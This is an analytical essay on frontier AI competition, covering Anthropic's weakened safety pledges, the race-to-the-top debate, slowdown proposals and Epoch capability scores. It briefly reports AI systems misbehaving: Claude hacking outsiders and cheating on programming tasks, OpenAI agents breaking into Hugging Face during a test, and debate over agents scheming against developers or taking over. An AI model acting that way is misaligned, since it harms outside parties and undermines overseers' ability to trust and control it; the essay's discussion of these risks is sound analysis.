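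Companies can copy one another's retreats too. From 2024 to 2026, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their bans on military applications, according to the Future of Life Institute. "Boy oh boy has that changed," Max Tegmark, the institute's chair, said in Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026). People disagree about whether military work makes a company less safe, but Anthropic's place near the front didn't keep any of the four, including Anthropic itself, from giving up the restriction.

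### The promise to pause

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its safety procedures couldn't keep up, as quoted in PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*. Of Anthropic's promises, this one could have held it back the most. In version 3.0 of the policy, Anthropic promised to maintain its existing safeguards whatever its competitors did, but it turned many of the stricter measures it had planned for future models into recommendations for the industry as a whole.

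Anthropic's main reason, given in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If one company paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful company would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen. An executive told *TIME* that unilateral commitments made no sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", a remark quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*.

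There were practical reasons too. Some of the strictest requirements may be impossible for one company to meet. A RAND report had concluded that security strong enough to stop the most capable state hackers was "currently not possible" and would probably need help from national security agencies. The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive to overlook danger, because admitting that a model had crossed a threshold could trigger enormous costs or a pause.

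The old promise was weaker than it sounded. Starting with its second version in 2024, the policy had a footnote that let Anthropic lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to pass the same danger threshold without equivalent protections. Williams and Freund thought it unlikely that Anthropic would ever have paused, and they concluded that an honest retreat was better than a promise it wouldn't keep. They also criticized the company for letting people believe the promise was binding. Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close outside observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments. Some of them decided that no AI company's safety promises were worth anything.

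Anthropic's reasoning is hard to reconcile with the race to the top. If restraint by one company reliably drew the others after it, a pause would be the most powerful example Anthropic could set. But Anthropic concluded that its competitors would probably keep going. Both views can be right only if companies follow an example only when it requires little sacrifice, which seems roughly to match the record. A company gives up far less by publishing a framework, filtering out bioweapons questions and letting in a few evaluators than by stopping training of better models. Anthropic wrote that it had introduced its current safeguards on its own "at reasonable costs", and that this might not remain true of the next ones.

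Version 3.0 makes some conditional promises. If Anthropic has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it will delay until it can make a strong case that the model is safe or no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its serious competitors can make such a case for their own models, Anthropic will delay until it can too. And if one competitor finds a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, Anthropic will make "a significant effort" to match it, though not necessarily by delaying.

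Three companies are close together at the front, so the promise about a lead may never apply. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead to use for safety. The promise to match a better safeguard is more likely to matter, and it would let another company raise Anthropic's standards. The Future of Life Institute already ranks OpenAI first for risk assessment because OpenAI runs a broader set of tests and works with a wider range of outside testers.

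### "Not a safe AI company"

On November 18, 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. Its signatories say that Anthropic warns about AI that improves itself, "yet races to build it first". They accuse the company of using its safety reputation to win over investors, employees and the public while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges and lobbied for self-serving regulation". They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company".

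More than 1,000 people had signed by November 24, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) in *AISN #86*. They include the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the psychologist Steven Pinker, campaigners for a pause in AI development, and Guillaume Verdon, who founded a movement to speed it up. Constantin (2026) reports in *'Not a safe AI company'* that Dan Hendrycks, who runs the center, said the signatories "disagree on almost everything" but were all alarmed by a company that had persuaded itself that everyone would benefit if it won. Such a broad coalition shows that distrust of Anthropic is widespread, but some of its members want AI companies to stop, while others want them to share their models more freely.

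The accusation of racing is well founded, since Amodei says the company needs to be at the frontier and that this speeds up the field. "Quietly" is unfair, at least about the February change, which Anthropic explained in a long public post. The lobbying charge is more complicated. In October 2026 somebody leaked a draft federal AI bill that Anthropic had given to a few congressional offices and that would have overridden a good deal of state law. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) judged it "not clearly superior to passing nothing". Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, replied that the draft put ideas the company had advocated for months into legislative language and left out some of what it wanted. *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (Mowshowitz, 2026) said this reply missed the point. By the end of November, Amodei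 was arguing that a federal law should mainly set minimum standards and that states should be free to go further in most areas. Public criticism may have improved Anthropic's position in this case.

Amodei had given his fullest reply to charges like these a month before the statement, when he answered Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI. Calvin had listed nine things that made him doubt the company, including $500 billion in deals for computing power, heavy spending on automated AI research, the dropped promise to pause and the draft bill. He also objected to Anthropic's comment that "you can't do safety from second place", and to a letter in which it had told Congress that a misconfiguration, not misaligned goals, caused incidents of Claude hacking outsiders. Anthropic later walked that letter back.

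According to Mowshowitz's summary of the reply, Amodei called the computing deals and research spending ordinary business, defended the policy changes as necessary flexibility, and accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better. He had begun the reply with his own list of nine decisions that had cost Anthropic money and made AI safer. They included supporting California's safety law when regulation was unpopular, refusing to sell to companies under Chinese control, and delaying Mythos, a step he thought had "likely sacrificed a significant chunk of a several-month model lead".

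The list is decent evidence that Anthropic will give up money and time for safety. Mowshowitz agrees that the sacrifices were substantial, though he suspects that other considerations left the company little choice in several cases. The list is weaker evidence for the race to the top, which requires competitors to respond to those sacrifices. In October, Anthropic said that the Chinese model GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos at exploiting security flaws. Anthropic's delay gave defenders four useful months to prepare, but it didn't stop others from building similar abilities.

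Some critics accept much of Amodei's account but still reject the strategy. CA23 grants that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices. Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic draws other companies into two races at once, one toward superintelligence and one toward better safety practices. If he is right that even the best current practices are far from good enough, the second race doesn't make up for the first. Nate Soares (So8res), president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, makes a moral argument in *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (2026). He isn't sure whether it is right to build a technology that threatens everyone because you expect to do it more safely than the competition. But he is sure that anyone who does so has an even greater duty to "change the circumstances" that make it seem necessary.

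### Telling a pull from an extra racer

Amodei claims that there is less risk with Anthropic than there would be without it. Nobody can rerun the past six years without Anthropic to check, but some kinds of evidence would support his claim better than a list of the company's good deeds.

The dates when rivals adopted Anthropic's practices are some evidence. If Anthropic is pulling its rivals up, they should adopt its practices before a law requires it or an accident frightens them into it. The first safety policies after 2023 come close to fitting this pattern, but embedded evaluators don't. Rivals' internal records would be better evidence. Lawsuits can expose such records, as the one between Musk and OpenAI did when it revealed what OpenAI's founders really thought about DeepMind. A message from a manager at OpenAI or Google proposing a safety practice because three job candidates had just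 gone to Anthropic would support Amodei's case more than his own recollection does. He could help by naming some of the practices.

How much rivals sacrifice also matters. A competitor that delays a profitable model or turns away customers has changed its behavior more than one that publishes a framework. It would also help to know whether good practices spread just as well from companies that aren't leading. If they do, Anthropic could have much of the benefit without pushing the frontier.

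A fair account would weigh these benefits against the models that competitors built sooner because Anthropic was there, which Amodei's list of nine decisions leaves out. OpenAI or Google may have shortened its testing to answer a new version of Claude. Anthropic's success may also have brought in money that would otherwise have stayed out of AI. Its share sale alone raised more than $81 billion.

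Anthropic has now started something like a fair test of this view. On November 30 it paused the general release of new frontier models until its safety and security measures catch up, according to *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* (Eadicicco, 2026), and it also delayed training its next one. Both steps are voluntary and could be expensive. If a competitor with a comparable model ready to sell also holds it back, that will be better evidence of a race to the top than anything so far. But competitors may instead use the time to take Anthropic's customers, which would support the argument Anthropic made in February for not promising to pause.

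## The view that competition decides, whoever is in charge

Many people think a leading AI company has so little room to be careful that it hardly matters who runs it. If competitors do take Anthropic's customers during its pause, these people will feel they predicted it. They argue that a conscientious chief executive has the same rivals, investors and bills as a reckless one, so their companies will behave much alike after a few years. They therefore reject the fourth premise of the argument for caring who is first, that the few people in charge could choose otherwise.

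### Slowing down alone

Askell, Brundage and Hadfield made an early case for this view in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (2019), written while they worked at OpenAI. They point out that in most industries, companies make their products safe because customers avoid dangerous ones, injured people sue and regulators step in. These pressures are weaker in AI because customers can't easily tell how risky a model is, and a bad failure could hurt many people who never bought it. Being careful also takes time, which puts a company at a disadvantage if the first to sell a new kind of system gets most of the rewards.

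Competition can make AI development go wrong even if nobody is greedy. Askell and colleagues believe that many AI companies would like to take fewer risks than competition pushes them to take. But a company that takes more care by itself bears the whole burden, while its rivals get ahead and their models remain as dangerous as before. This is a collective action problem because everyone would be better off if all the companies held back, but each loses by doing so alone.

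A company that slows down could lose customers quickly. *“裁判”不想给阿莫迪吹暂停*, an article about the calls for a slowdown on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻, describes a hypothetical company that delays a release by three months for more safety checks. A competitor releases its next model a week later, developers and business customers switch, and investors lose confidence. *What if Anthropic is right* calls a pause by one company "surrender" because money and engineers would leave along with the customers.

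Askell and colleagues are more guarded, conceding that being first may be worth less than people assume. A company in second place can copy the leader's research and learn more about the market before committing itself, and in many industries latecomers have done better. If AI is like those industries, a company can slow down and still succeed. A leader also has less reason to cut corners the further ahead it is, so competitive pressure should be strongest among companies that are nearly level, as the top three are now.

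They also say that cooperation is easier if companies trust each other, if they would all suffer from a race, and if a company that keeps its word loses little when another breaks its own. AI companies would all suffer from a catastrophe, but trust is harder to find among people who have spent years suing and denouncing each other.

### Who gets to the front

A second argument works even if no leader ever gives in to pressure. Suppose ten people found AI companies, some much more cautious than others, and none of them ever changes their mind. The less cautious founders will tend to raise more money and release models sooner, which puts their companies ahead. Ten years later, the leading companies all have fairly incautious leaders because the more cautious founders have fallen behind.

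OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes something like this at his own company, though he isn't arguing for the view. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI realized around 2017 that progress depended on computing power, and sought much more of it than it had planned to use. It believed this was the only way to be at the frontier and influence how AGI affected the world. He says OpenAI now directs its research toward recursive self-improvement because it sees this as "the only way to remain at the frontier of AI research". Pachocki adds that he doesn't necessarily think the field should greatly speed up research. If he is right about what the frontier requires, a research chief who refused to take either step would now be running a less important laboratory.

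Some cautious people also leave by choice. When Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, he wrote of it and OpenAI that "Neither company is acting responsibly". Each such resignation leaves a staff slightly more comfortable with racing. But this sorting is far from perfect, because some cautious people stay. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly supported Coxon and put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10 percent.

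Anthropic is an awkward case for the selection argument. It talks about danger more than its main rivals do, yet Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, describes it as currently winning the race, with two profitable quarters in a row. If caution were fatal, Anthropic should have fallen behind. A defender of the argument can reply that a company's behavior is what counts, and that Anthropic dropped its promise to pause before it ever had to keep it. This reply is reasonable, but if survival itself is treated as proof that a company wasn't cautious, no evidence could count against the argument.

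### The bills

The third argument is about money the companies have already promised to spend. According to 华尔街见闻, OpenAI's finance chief, Sarah Friar, said the company had committed to as much as $600 billion in server rental over five years, while its revenue was growing more slowly. That averages up to $120 billion a year, so OpenAI could owe around $30 billion for servers during a three-month delay. It would still sell its existing models during those months, but customers would have less reason to choose them as rivals' models improved.

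Many people outside the companies also need the boom to continue. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* estimates that about 40 percent of the stock market is tied to hopes for AI, and that a third of American wealth is in those shares. A chief executive who announced a long halt might have to justify it to many pension funds.

Even so, leaders with large bills sometimes turn down money. In September Altman said that OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026, because it had too much safety work to do and would do it better as a private company. OpenAI may also have had good commercial reasons to wait, so it is hard to tell how much of a sacrifice this was. In April Altman had reportedly wanted to sell shares as early as the fourth quarter, and Friar had said the company wasn't ready.

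### What the insiders say

By the summer of 2026, people inside the companies were also arguing that competition limits what any one company can do. In July Axios described a growing consensus that AI might soon have to slow down, but that "no single lab can afford to pull the brake alone". It called this a prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone may be safer if all slow down, but anyone who slows alone risks defeat. More than 1,200 AI company employees had signed a petition making the same point. In June, in a statement quoted by the Daily Caller News Foundation, Anthropic had said it expected that it "would slow down or temporarily pause" if other developers near the frontier verifiably did so.

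In September Pachocki wrote that no company had solved alignment and monitoring well enough "to continue responsibly scaling at maximum speed for much longer". Six days later Amodei published his first essay on pacing, and Musk, Altman and Hassabis endorsed it within nine hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, notes that the leaders might have had another motive, since Congress was under pressure to act and the companies could hope to avoid a crackdown on somebody else's terms.

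This view would be convenient for the companies if it were true, because nobody can blame a company for racing if it has no choice. A company would say it couldn't slow down alone whether it was really trapped or wanted to keep going and still be thought responsible, so its actions are better evidence than its statements.

OpenAI paused parts of its model development after its agents attacked Hugging Face in July, and it still released Astra in September. The short pause evidently didn't make it lose its place. Altman said that OpenAI didn't need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing AI safety, according to ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026). Pachocki promised that OpenAI would "unilaterally withhold further scaling as needed", which is hard to reconcile with the view that competition leaves companies no choice.

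If competition prevents a company from being careful, the company should welcome rules that bind its competitors too. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, accuses OpenAI of trying to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in several states, including Massachusetts. A company may honestly object to a particular bill, but one that keeps opposing such bills can't blame competition alone when it isn't careful.

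David Sacks, a former Trump administration official, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to slow down without waiting for the government. "If you don't," he wrote, "we'll know this was just another bid for regulatory capture." The test is not entirely fair, because a company that really couldn't slow down alone would also fail it. Anthropic's decision in November to delay its next model partly answers him.

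The insiders are probably right that a company that stopped for a year or more would lose its place, but companies have shown that they can stop for weeks. Nobody has really tried stopping for a few months. Askell and colleagues warned in 2019 that treating companies as though they cared only about profit can be self-fulfilling, and the same may be true of telling everyone that no company can slow down alone. Investors who hear this often enough will see a chief executive who tries to slow down as incompetent.

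Karpf accepts much of the structural argument without excusing the people who make it. He thinks a few unregulated companies racing for customers and investors are "a recipe for the worst possible outcomes". But he thinks none of this is inevitable, because regulation changes what the market rewards. He also thinks Amodei shouldn't be the one to decide how fast the industry moves.

### If nobody can align superintelligence

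Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute have a more drastic reason for thinking that the builder's character doesn't matter. Their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, is about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at almost every mental task. They hold that nobody knows how to align such a system or is close to finding out, so a careful company would fail just as a careless one would. "The AI's preferences aren't sneezed onto it by whoever's standing closest," they write in reply to people who want the good guys to win, on a page of the book's website titled *Isn't it smarter to rush ahead*.

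Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, sets out their reasoning. Developers adjust billions of numbers until a model performs well, but they can't read those numbers to see what it will do in a new situation. Training a system to succeed also makes it act as though it wants things, which may not be what its developers intended. Evolution, for example, favored people who survived and reproduced, and they ended up craving ice cream. A superintelligence with strange goals would have little reason to keep people around, and it would win any conflict with them. Engineers usually learn from their failures, but they couldn't learn from this one because nobody would survive it.

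Yudkowsky and Soares think the people in charge can make a difference only by choosing not to build superintelligence. The first company to reach AGI in the ordinary sense would still have to decide whether to go on to superintelligence, and competition would push it to do so. Yudkowsky and Soares therefore want a treaty under which governments would monitor most high-performance AI chips and shut down any research that could lead to superintelligence.

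The best reply is that developers may never have to align a superintelligence themselves. *If anyone builds it, everyone will plausibly be fine* proposes that developers start with agents they can trust with research tasks that would take a human expert about a year. Those agents would build a system that can be trusted with two-year tasks, that system would build the next, and so on. Each generation would only have to align a successor slightly more capable than itself. Many weaker agents could work together to grade a stronger one. They could also test it with questions about past events, using answers they had looked up and kept hidden from it.

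This chain depends on the first link. One commenter objects that the proposal assumes what it needs to prove, since Claude still cheated on programming tasks that take an hour. A program can often catch that kind of cheating, but no such check exists for whether a change to an AI makes it more obedient or just better at escaping oversight. The post's author admits that early agents might scheme against their developers, but sees no reason to be nearly certain of it, and thinks the arguments in the book are consistent with any chance of AI takeover from 10 to 90 percent.

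Kraus also says the book doesn't make clear why Yudkowsky and Soares expect a clean break between systems weak enough to study safely and the first ones strong enough to kill everyone. If abilities grow more gradually, lessons from one generation should still be useful for the next. He finds their story of an AI takeover implausible because the AI can solve the Riemann hypothesis but its makers do no real safety testing. Less than a year after his review, an unreleased OpenAI model solved one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, which include the Riemann hypothesis. OpenAI does test its models, but its agents broke into Hugging Face during a test.

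Some of the people building these systems agree with Yudkowsky and Soares about how little anyone knows today. Hubinger wrote that Anthropic has no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and is "not clearly on track" to have one. That doesn't rule out someone finding one in time. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small, and he rejects the idea that building AI is like rolling "grim cosmic dice" with fixed odds. He says Anthropic would stop if it believed that nobody could build AI safely.

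If the step-by-step approach can work, the builder's character matters a great deal at the point when someone has to decide whether the first research agents can be trusted to train their successors. A company with a rival a month behind would be tempted to decide too soon.

### If safety needs a decade

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks alignment is possible but will take much more time than any company or country can provide. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, writes that getting the risk very low would require many years of slowdown, and that the US lead over China is "nowhere near that long". Even a perfectly responsible American company would therefore run out of time, as would an American government that controlled every company in the country.

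By the group's estimates, one company can do little to slow AI progress. It calculates that Anthropic's six-week delay in training its next model will postpone dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. Anthropic has also promised to wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to help develop the next. If it did this throughout the period of rapid progress, full automation of AI research would come about two weeks later. Amodei wants a law that would make every company wait 60 to 90 days, which would delay the same milestone by about two months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, but they would have to be too low by a factor of ten or more for any of these measures to delay progress by years.

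The group's own proposal, a scenario called Plan A, is presented in *AI 2040* (Kokotajlo, Larsen and colleagues, 2026) as a recommendation, not a prediction. In it, the American and Chinese governments act to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* compares it to an arms control deal that would give both countries time to make their systems safe without fearing that the other was cutting corners. Larsen says in Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim is to spread the transition over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

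Plan A would also make who is first matter much less. In the scenario, published on the AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* website, all AI research becomes public and dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. Life would still change quickly, with only 8 percent of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s, according to *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*.

Amodei answers that a much shorter delay would help. In September he wrote that "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical abilities could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. He thinks slowing down made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak for anyone to learn much about the dangers from them, but that people can learn a lot from today's models. He agrees that democracies can't slow down by more than their lead over China without letting Chinese projects pull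 ahead.

The disagreement is mostly about how long alignment will take, and nobody has a good way to estimate that. In 2018 Brockman forecast that safety would be solved in three years, which is a reason to be wary of short estimates. If the AI Futures Project is right, a deal with China is probably necessary. Lifland wants the United States to pause AI research now, to buy time and show China that it is serious, and then to negotiate. If China were determined to race anyway, he would have the United States resume research as slowly as it could without losing.

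Many people in Washington consider such a deal hopeless. In September, according to Axios, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause". *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) argues that this assumes too much about the interests of China and the United States. A country that loses control of a superintelligence suffers along with everybody else, even if it won the race. Leaders who think this is likely enough and bad enough should want to pause for purely selfish reasons.

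Roussel and colleagues don't think governments are ready to hold back yet, and in their model two countries are most tempted to race when they are nearly level. They are encouraged by opinion polls, expert warnings and the safety institutes that governments have set up since 2023. These are weak evidence, since Bessent ruled out a pause after all of them. He also said that if China pulled ahead on AI, "then nothing else matters". A government that believes this will race, because it thinks losing to China is at least as bad as losing control of AI.

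Governments can change their minds about which is worse, and the heads of AI companies have some influence over them, even if competition leaves them little freedom in running their own businesses. Altman was already talking to White House officials about a slowdown in July. By the end of November, the White House had taken steps to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, though this would not slow AI training.

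## Who is ahead now, and by how much

Anthropic and OpenAI are roughly tied for the lead in early December 2026. Google's language models seem somewhat behind theirs, though Google owns more AI computers than anyone else, and the best Chinese models trail by about half a year. The size of these gaps matters for the argument about competition, because a company can only use its lead to take more time on safety if it has one.

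### How Epoch scores a model

Developers use benchmarks, which are standard tests of subjects such as programming, mathematics and science, to compare models. Any one benchmark soon stops being useful because the best models all get nearly full marks. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry, therefore combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index.

The method comes from educational testing, where examiners may need to compare students who took different exams. In Epoch AI's *Methodology*, every model has a capability, C, and every benchmark has a difficulty, D, and a slope, a. The model's expected score on that benchmark is:

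expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50 percent. The benchmark's slope determines how quickly scores rise as models improve. For example, the benchmarks WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but slopes of 0.08 and 0.21. A model whose capability rises from 140 to 150 should go from 39 to 59 percent on WeirdML, and from 25 to 72 percent on ARC-AGI. ARC-AGI is therefore better for comparing models near that level, but worse for comparing much weaker or much stronger ones, because their scores are all close to 0 or 100 percent.

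Epoch collects benchmark results and estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together, looking for values that would make those results likely. A model needs at least four scores between 10 and 90 percent to get a rating. Epoch sets the scale by fixing Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

A score of 150 is meaningful only in comparison with other scores. When Epoch AI launched the index, a 5-point gain corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon measured by METR, an organization that tests AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in hours of human work, that a model can complete with a 50% success rate. If that relationship still holds, a model 8 points ahead can handle tasks about three times as long.

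The index shares the faults of the benchmarks behind it. It overrates models that developers have tuned for popular tests, and it can give a low score to a model that is excellent at only one thing.

### The latest scores

Anthropic's and OpenAI's best public models were tied at about 174 on Epoch AI's index in late November, according to the newsletter writer Parekh (2026) in *AI*. Epoch confirmed in a November 17 report, listed in *Our latest work*, that Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra top the index, but the score and the tie come from Parekh.

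The scores from Epoch AI for the other companies in this table date from May 2026 or earlier.

| Company | Best model by May 2026 | Score (90% range) | Later score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 Pro | 159 (156–167) | about 174 (GPT-6.2 Astra, November) |
| Google | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 157 (154–165) | |
| Anthropic | Claude Opus 4.7 | 156 (153–164) | about 174 (Claude Fable 5.2, November) |
| Meta | Muse Spark | 155 (151–164) | |
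| Moonshot AI (China) | Kimi K2.6 | 152 (148–159) | about 156 (Kimi K3, July, an outside estimate) |
| Alibaba (China) | Qwen 3.6 Max | 150 (147–159) | |
| Z.ai (China) | GLM-5.1 | 150 (148–157) | |

The ranges are wide enough that the top four in May could easily have been in a different order. xAI's Grok 4 scored 147 in July 2025, about the same as a model OpenAI released three months earlier.

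Google has probably slipped since May. In July, the Chinese model Kimi K3 came third on a competing index, run by Artificial Analysis, behind only Anthropic's and OpenAI's best models and ahead of everything Google had released. Google has since released Gemini 4, but Artificial Analysis (2026) found only a small gain in intelligence from one version to the next in November. More than half of the index consists of agent tasks and short programming problems, so it may miss some of Google's strengths, such as images and video.

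The top score rose by about 13 points between June and November, compared with about 6 at the usual pace. Epoch changed its statistical method on November 4, which may explain part of the jump. But by OpenAI's own measure, its base models' ability to predict unseen text also improved far faster in 2026 than in the three years before.

### How long a lead lasts

OpenAI's GPT-4 had the longest lead, topping the index for about a year after its release in March 2023, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). The next longest, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The lead changed hands 17 times between February 2024 and July 2026, and the median model stayed on top for about seven weeks, according to The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year while today's top models barely survive seven*.

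Companies keep the lead for longer than individual models do because a company's new model often overtakes its own previous one. Anthropic went more than a year without the lead. ProPakistani reported that Claude Fable 5 passed GPT-5.5 Pro in June 2026 by one point, which is much smaller than the uncertainty in either score. Judging by Epoch's May scores, Google's last lead seems to have lasted only two weeks, from February 19, 2026, when Gemini 3.1 Pro moved into first place, to March 5, when GPT-5.4 Pro passed it.

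Any lead among the top AI companies today is a matter of weeks. Leads can last longer, as GPT-4 stayed ahead for a year, but there were fewer serious competitors then, and most of them had only just started to spend heavily.

### Turning points into months

The top-ranked open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are mostly Chinese, so people often use them to estimate how far China is behind. From January 1 to May 28, 2026, the best open-weight model was on average 8 points behind the best closed one, with a 90 percent range of 7 to 11.

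Epoch AI calculates that the top score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, or about 1.17 points a month. At that rate, the eight-point gap is equivalent to just under seven months, but Epoch itself gives the lag as four months.

The difference comes mostly from a generous rule about what counts as catching up. For each day, Epoch takes the best open model and finds the last date on which the best closed model was not significantly better. To test this, it recalculates the index many times on random resamples of the benchmark results. If the open model beats the older closed model in at least 5 percent of these recalculations, Epoch counts it as having plausibly caught up, even though it is probably still worse. When Epoch instead requires the open model to have the higher score, the lag grows to six months. The remaining month or so comes from comparing models with a smooth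 trend instead of with actual releases, which raise scores in jumps.

Converting points to months also depends on which period's rate of progress is used. Epoch AI has estimated progress at about 15 points a year since April 2024 and about 8 before that, so an 8-point gap would equal about six and a half months at the newer rate and a year at the older one. At the rate from June to November 2026, it would equal about three months. The gap in months can therefore shrink while the difference in ability stays the same. The gap in months is more useful for judging how soon a rival will have a dangerous ability, but the gap in points is a better guide to what the leader can do today that the rival can't.

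### How far behind are the Chinese models?

Moonshot AI, a Chinese start-up, announced Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, and published results in which the model beat GPT-5.6 Sol, then OpenAI's newest model, on 19 of 35 benchmarks. Moonshot's selection included 24 tests of vision and agent work but none of serious mathematics, hacking or biology. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the analyst scaling01 (2026) then calculated Kimi K3's lag in several ways.

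| Method | Lag |
|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index, compared with the nearest American models | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
| Artificial Analysis index, compared with the American trend | 2.9 months |
| Epoch's index, compared with the nearest American models | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch's index, compared with the American trend | 6.1 months |
| Epoch's index, time for China to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview of April 2026 | 11 months |

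The last row forecasts how long Chinese models will take to match the best current American model, whereas the other rows show how long ago American models were as good as Kimi K3 is now. The forecast ranges from about 9 to 14 months, and the central estimate falls to under 9 months if Moonshot keeps to its own trend.

The choice of test matters as much as the formula. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks to measure how long open models take to match a score after a closed model first reaches it. For instance, OpenAI's o1-preview reached several scores in September 2024 that R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, reached 4.3 months later, in January 2025. The paper finds that open models lag by 4 to 6 months on public benchmarks and by 8 to 10 months on private ones, whose questions developers can't easily train on.

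This suggests that the makers of open models tune them harder to well-known tests. But the private figure may be too high. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies, whose errors can lower a model's score. OpenAI also paid for one of the private benchmarks, FrontierMath, and has access to most of its problems.

Hacking may be the most important ability to compare, since it is one of the first dangerous ones to arrive. AISI, Britain's AI Security Institute, found that Z.ai's June 2026 model, GLM-5.2, performed about as well as Anthropic's February model on narrow tasks and its November 2025 model on longer ones. That puts GLM-5.2 4 to 7 months behind, while earlier open models were 6 to 10 months behind. CAISI, AISI's American counterpart, judged GLM-5.2 "still significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. In October, Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*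 estimated that its successor, GLM-5.3, was 6 to 7 months behind. That fits Anthropic's statement the same month that GLM-5.3 nearly matched Mythos, which Anthropic had announced in April.

A fair estimate is that Chinese companies are six months behind American ones, though anything from three to ten months is defensible. Some of China's progress may depend on American releases. Anthropic has repeatedly accused Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. If they rely on it heavily, they will find it harder to keep up when American companies don't release their best models.

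### Unreleased models

Public scores don't always show who is ahead. Anthropic's staff had access to a version of Mythos Preview from February 24, 2026, when the best public model scored about 157. Scaling01 estimates Mythos Preview's score at 161, with a range of 158 to 166. If the February version was already that good, Anthropic was about four months ahead of any public model, at the usual pace of progress. Yet Anthropic didn't take the lead in Epoch's public scores until June.

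OpenAI may be in a similar position now. In November it published a chart of its models' prediction errors, where lower is better. Parekh reads the chart as showing errors of about 0.78 for GPT-6 Astra, 0.76 for GPT-6.2 Astra and 0.73 for an unreleased model. The unreleased model therefore improves on GPT-6.2 by more than GPT-6.2 improved on its predecessor from two months earlier. Each company measures prediction error on its own data, so nobody can use these figures to compare OpenAI with Anthropic or Google. Those companies presumably also have unreleased models better than their public ones.

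Anthropic's pause on general releases will make its public score an even less reliable guide to its internal progress. It could fall behind in the rankings this winter even if its unreleased models keep up with its competitors'. The six-week delay to training its next model is a real setback, but it is shorter than the time a typical model has spent at the top.

### Computing power

Computing power determines how large a model a company can train, how many experiments its researchers can run and how many agents it can put to work. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each leading American laboratory was using at the end of 2025, measured in equivalents of the H100, a widely used Nvidia chip.

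| Laboratory | H100 equivalents, December 2025 | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
| Meta | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| xAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

These totals include the chips that serve customers. In 2025, OpenAI used only about half its computing power for research and training.

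Anthropic has been catching up with OpenAI in spending on computing. It spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of almost $40 billion, while OpenAI has committed to about $50 billion for 2026. Anthropic's spending has been growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. If both kept growing at those rates, Anthropic would pass OpenAI in the second half of 2027. According to Parekh, Anthropic has also promised more future spending than OpenAI, about $895 billion against $750 billion.

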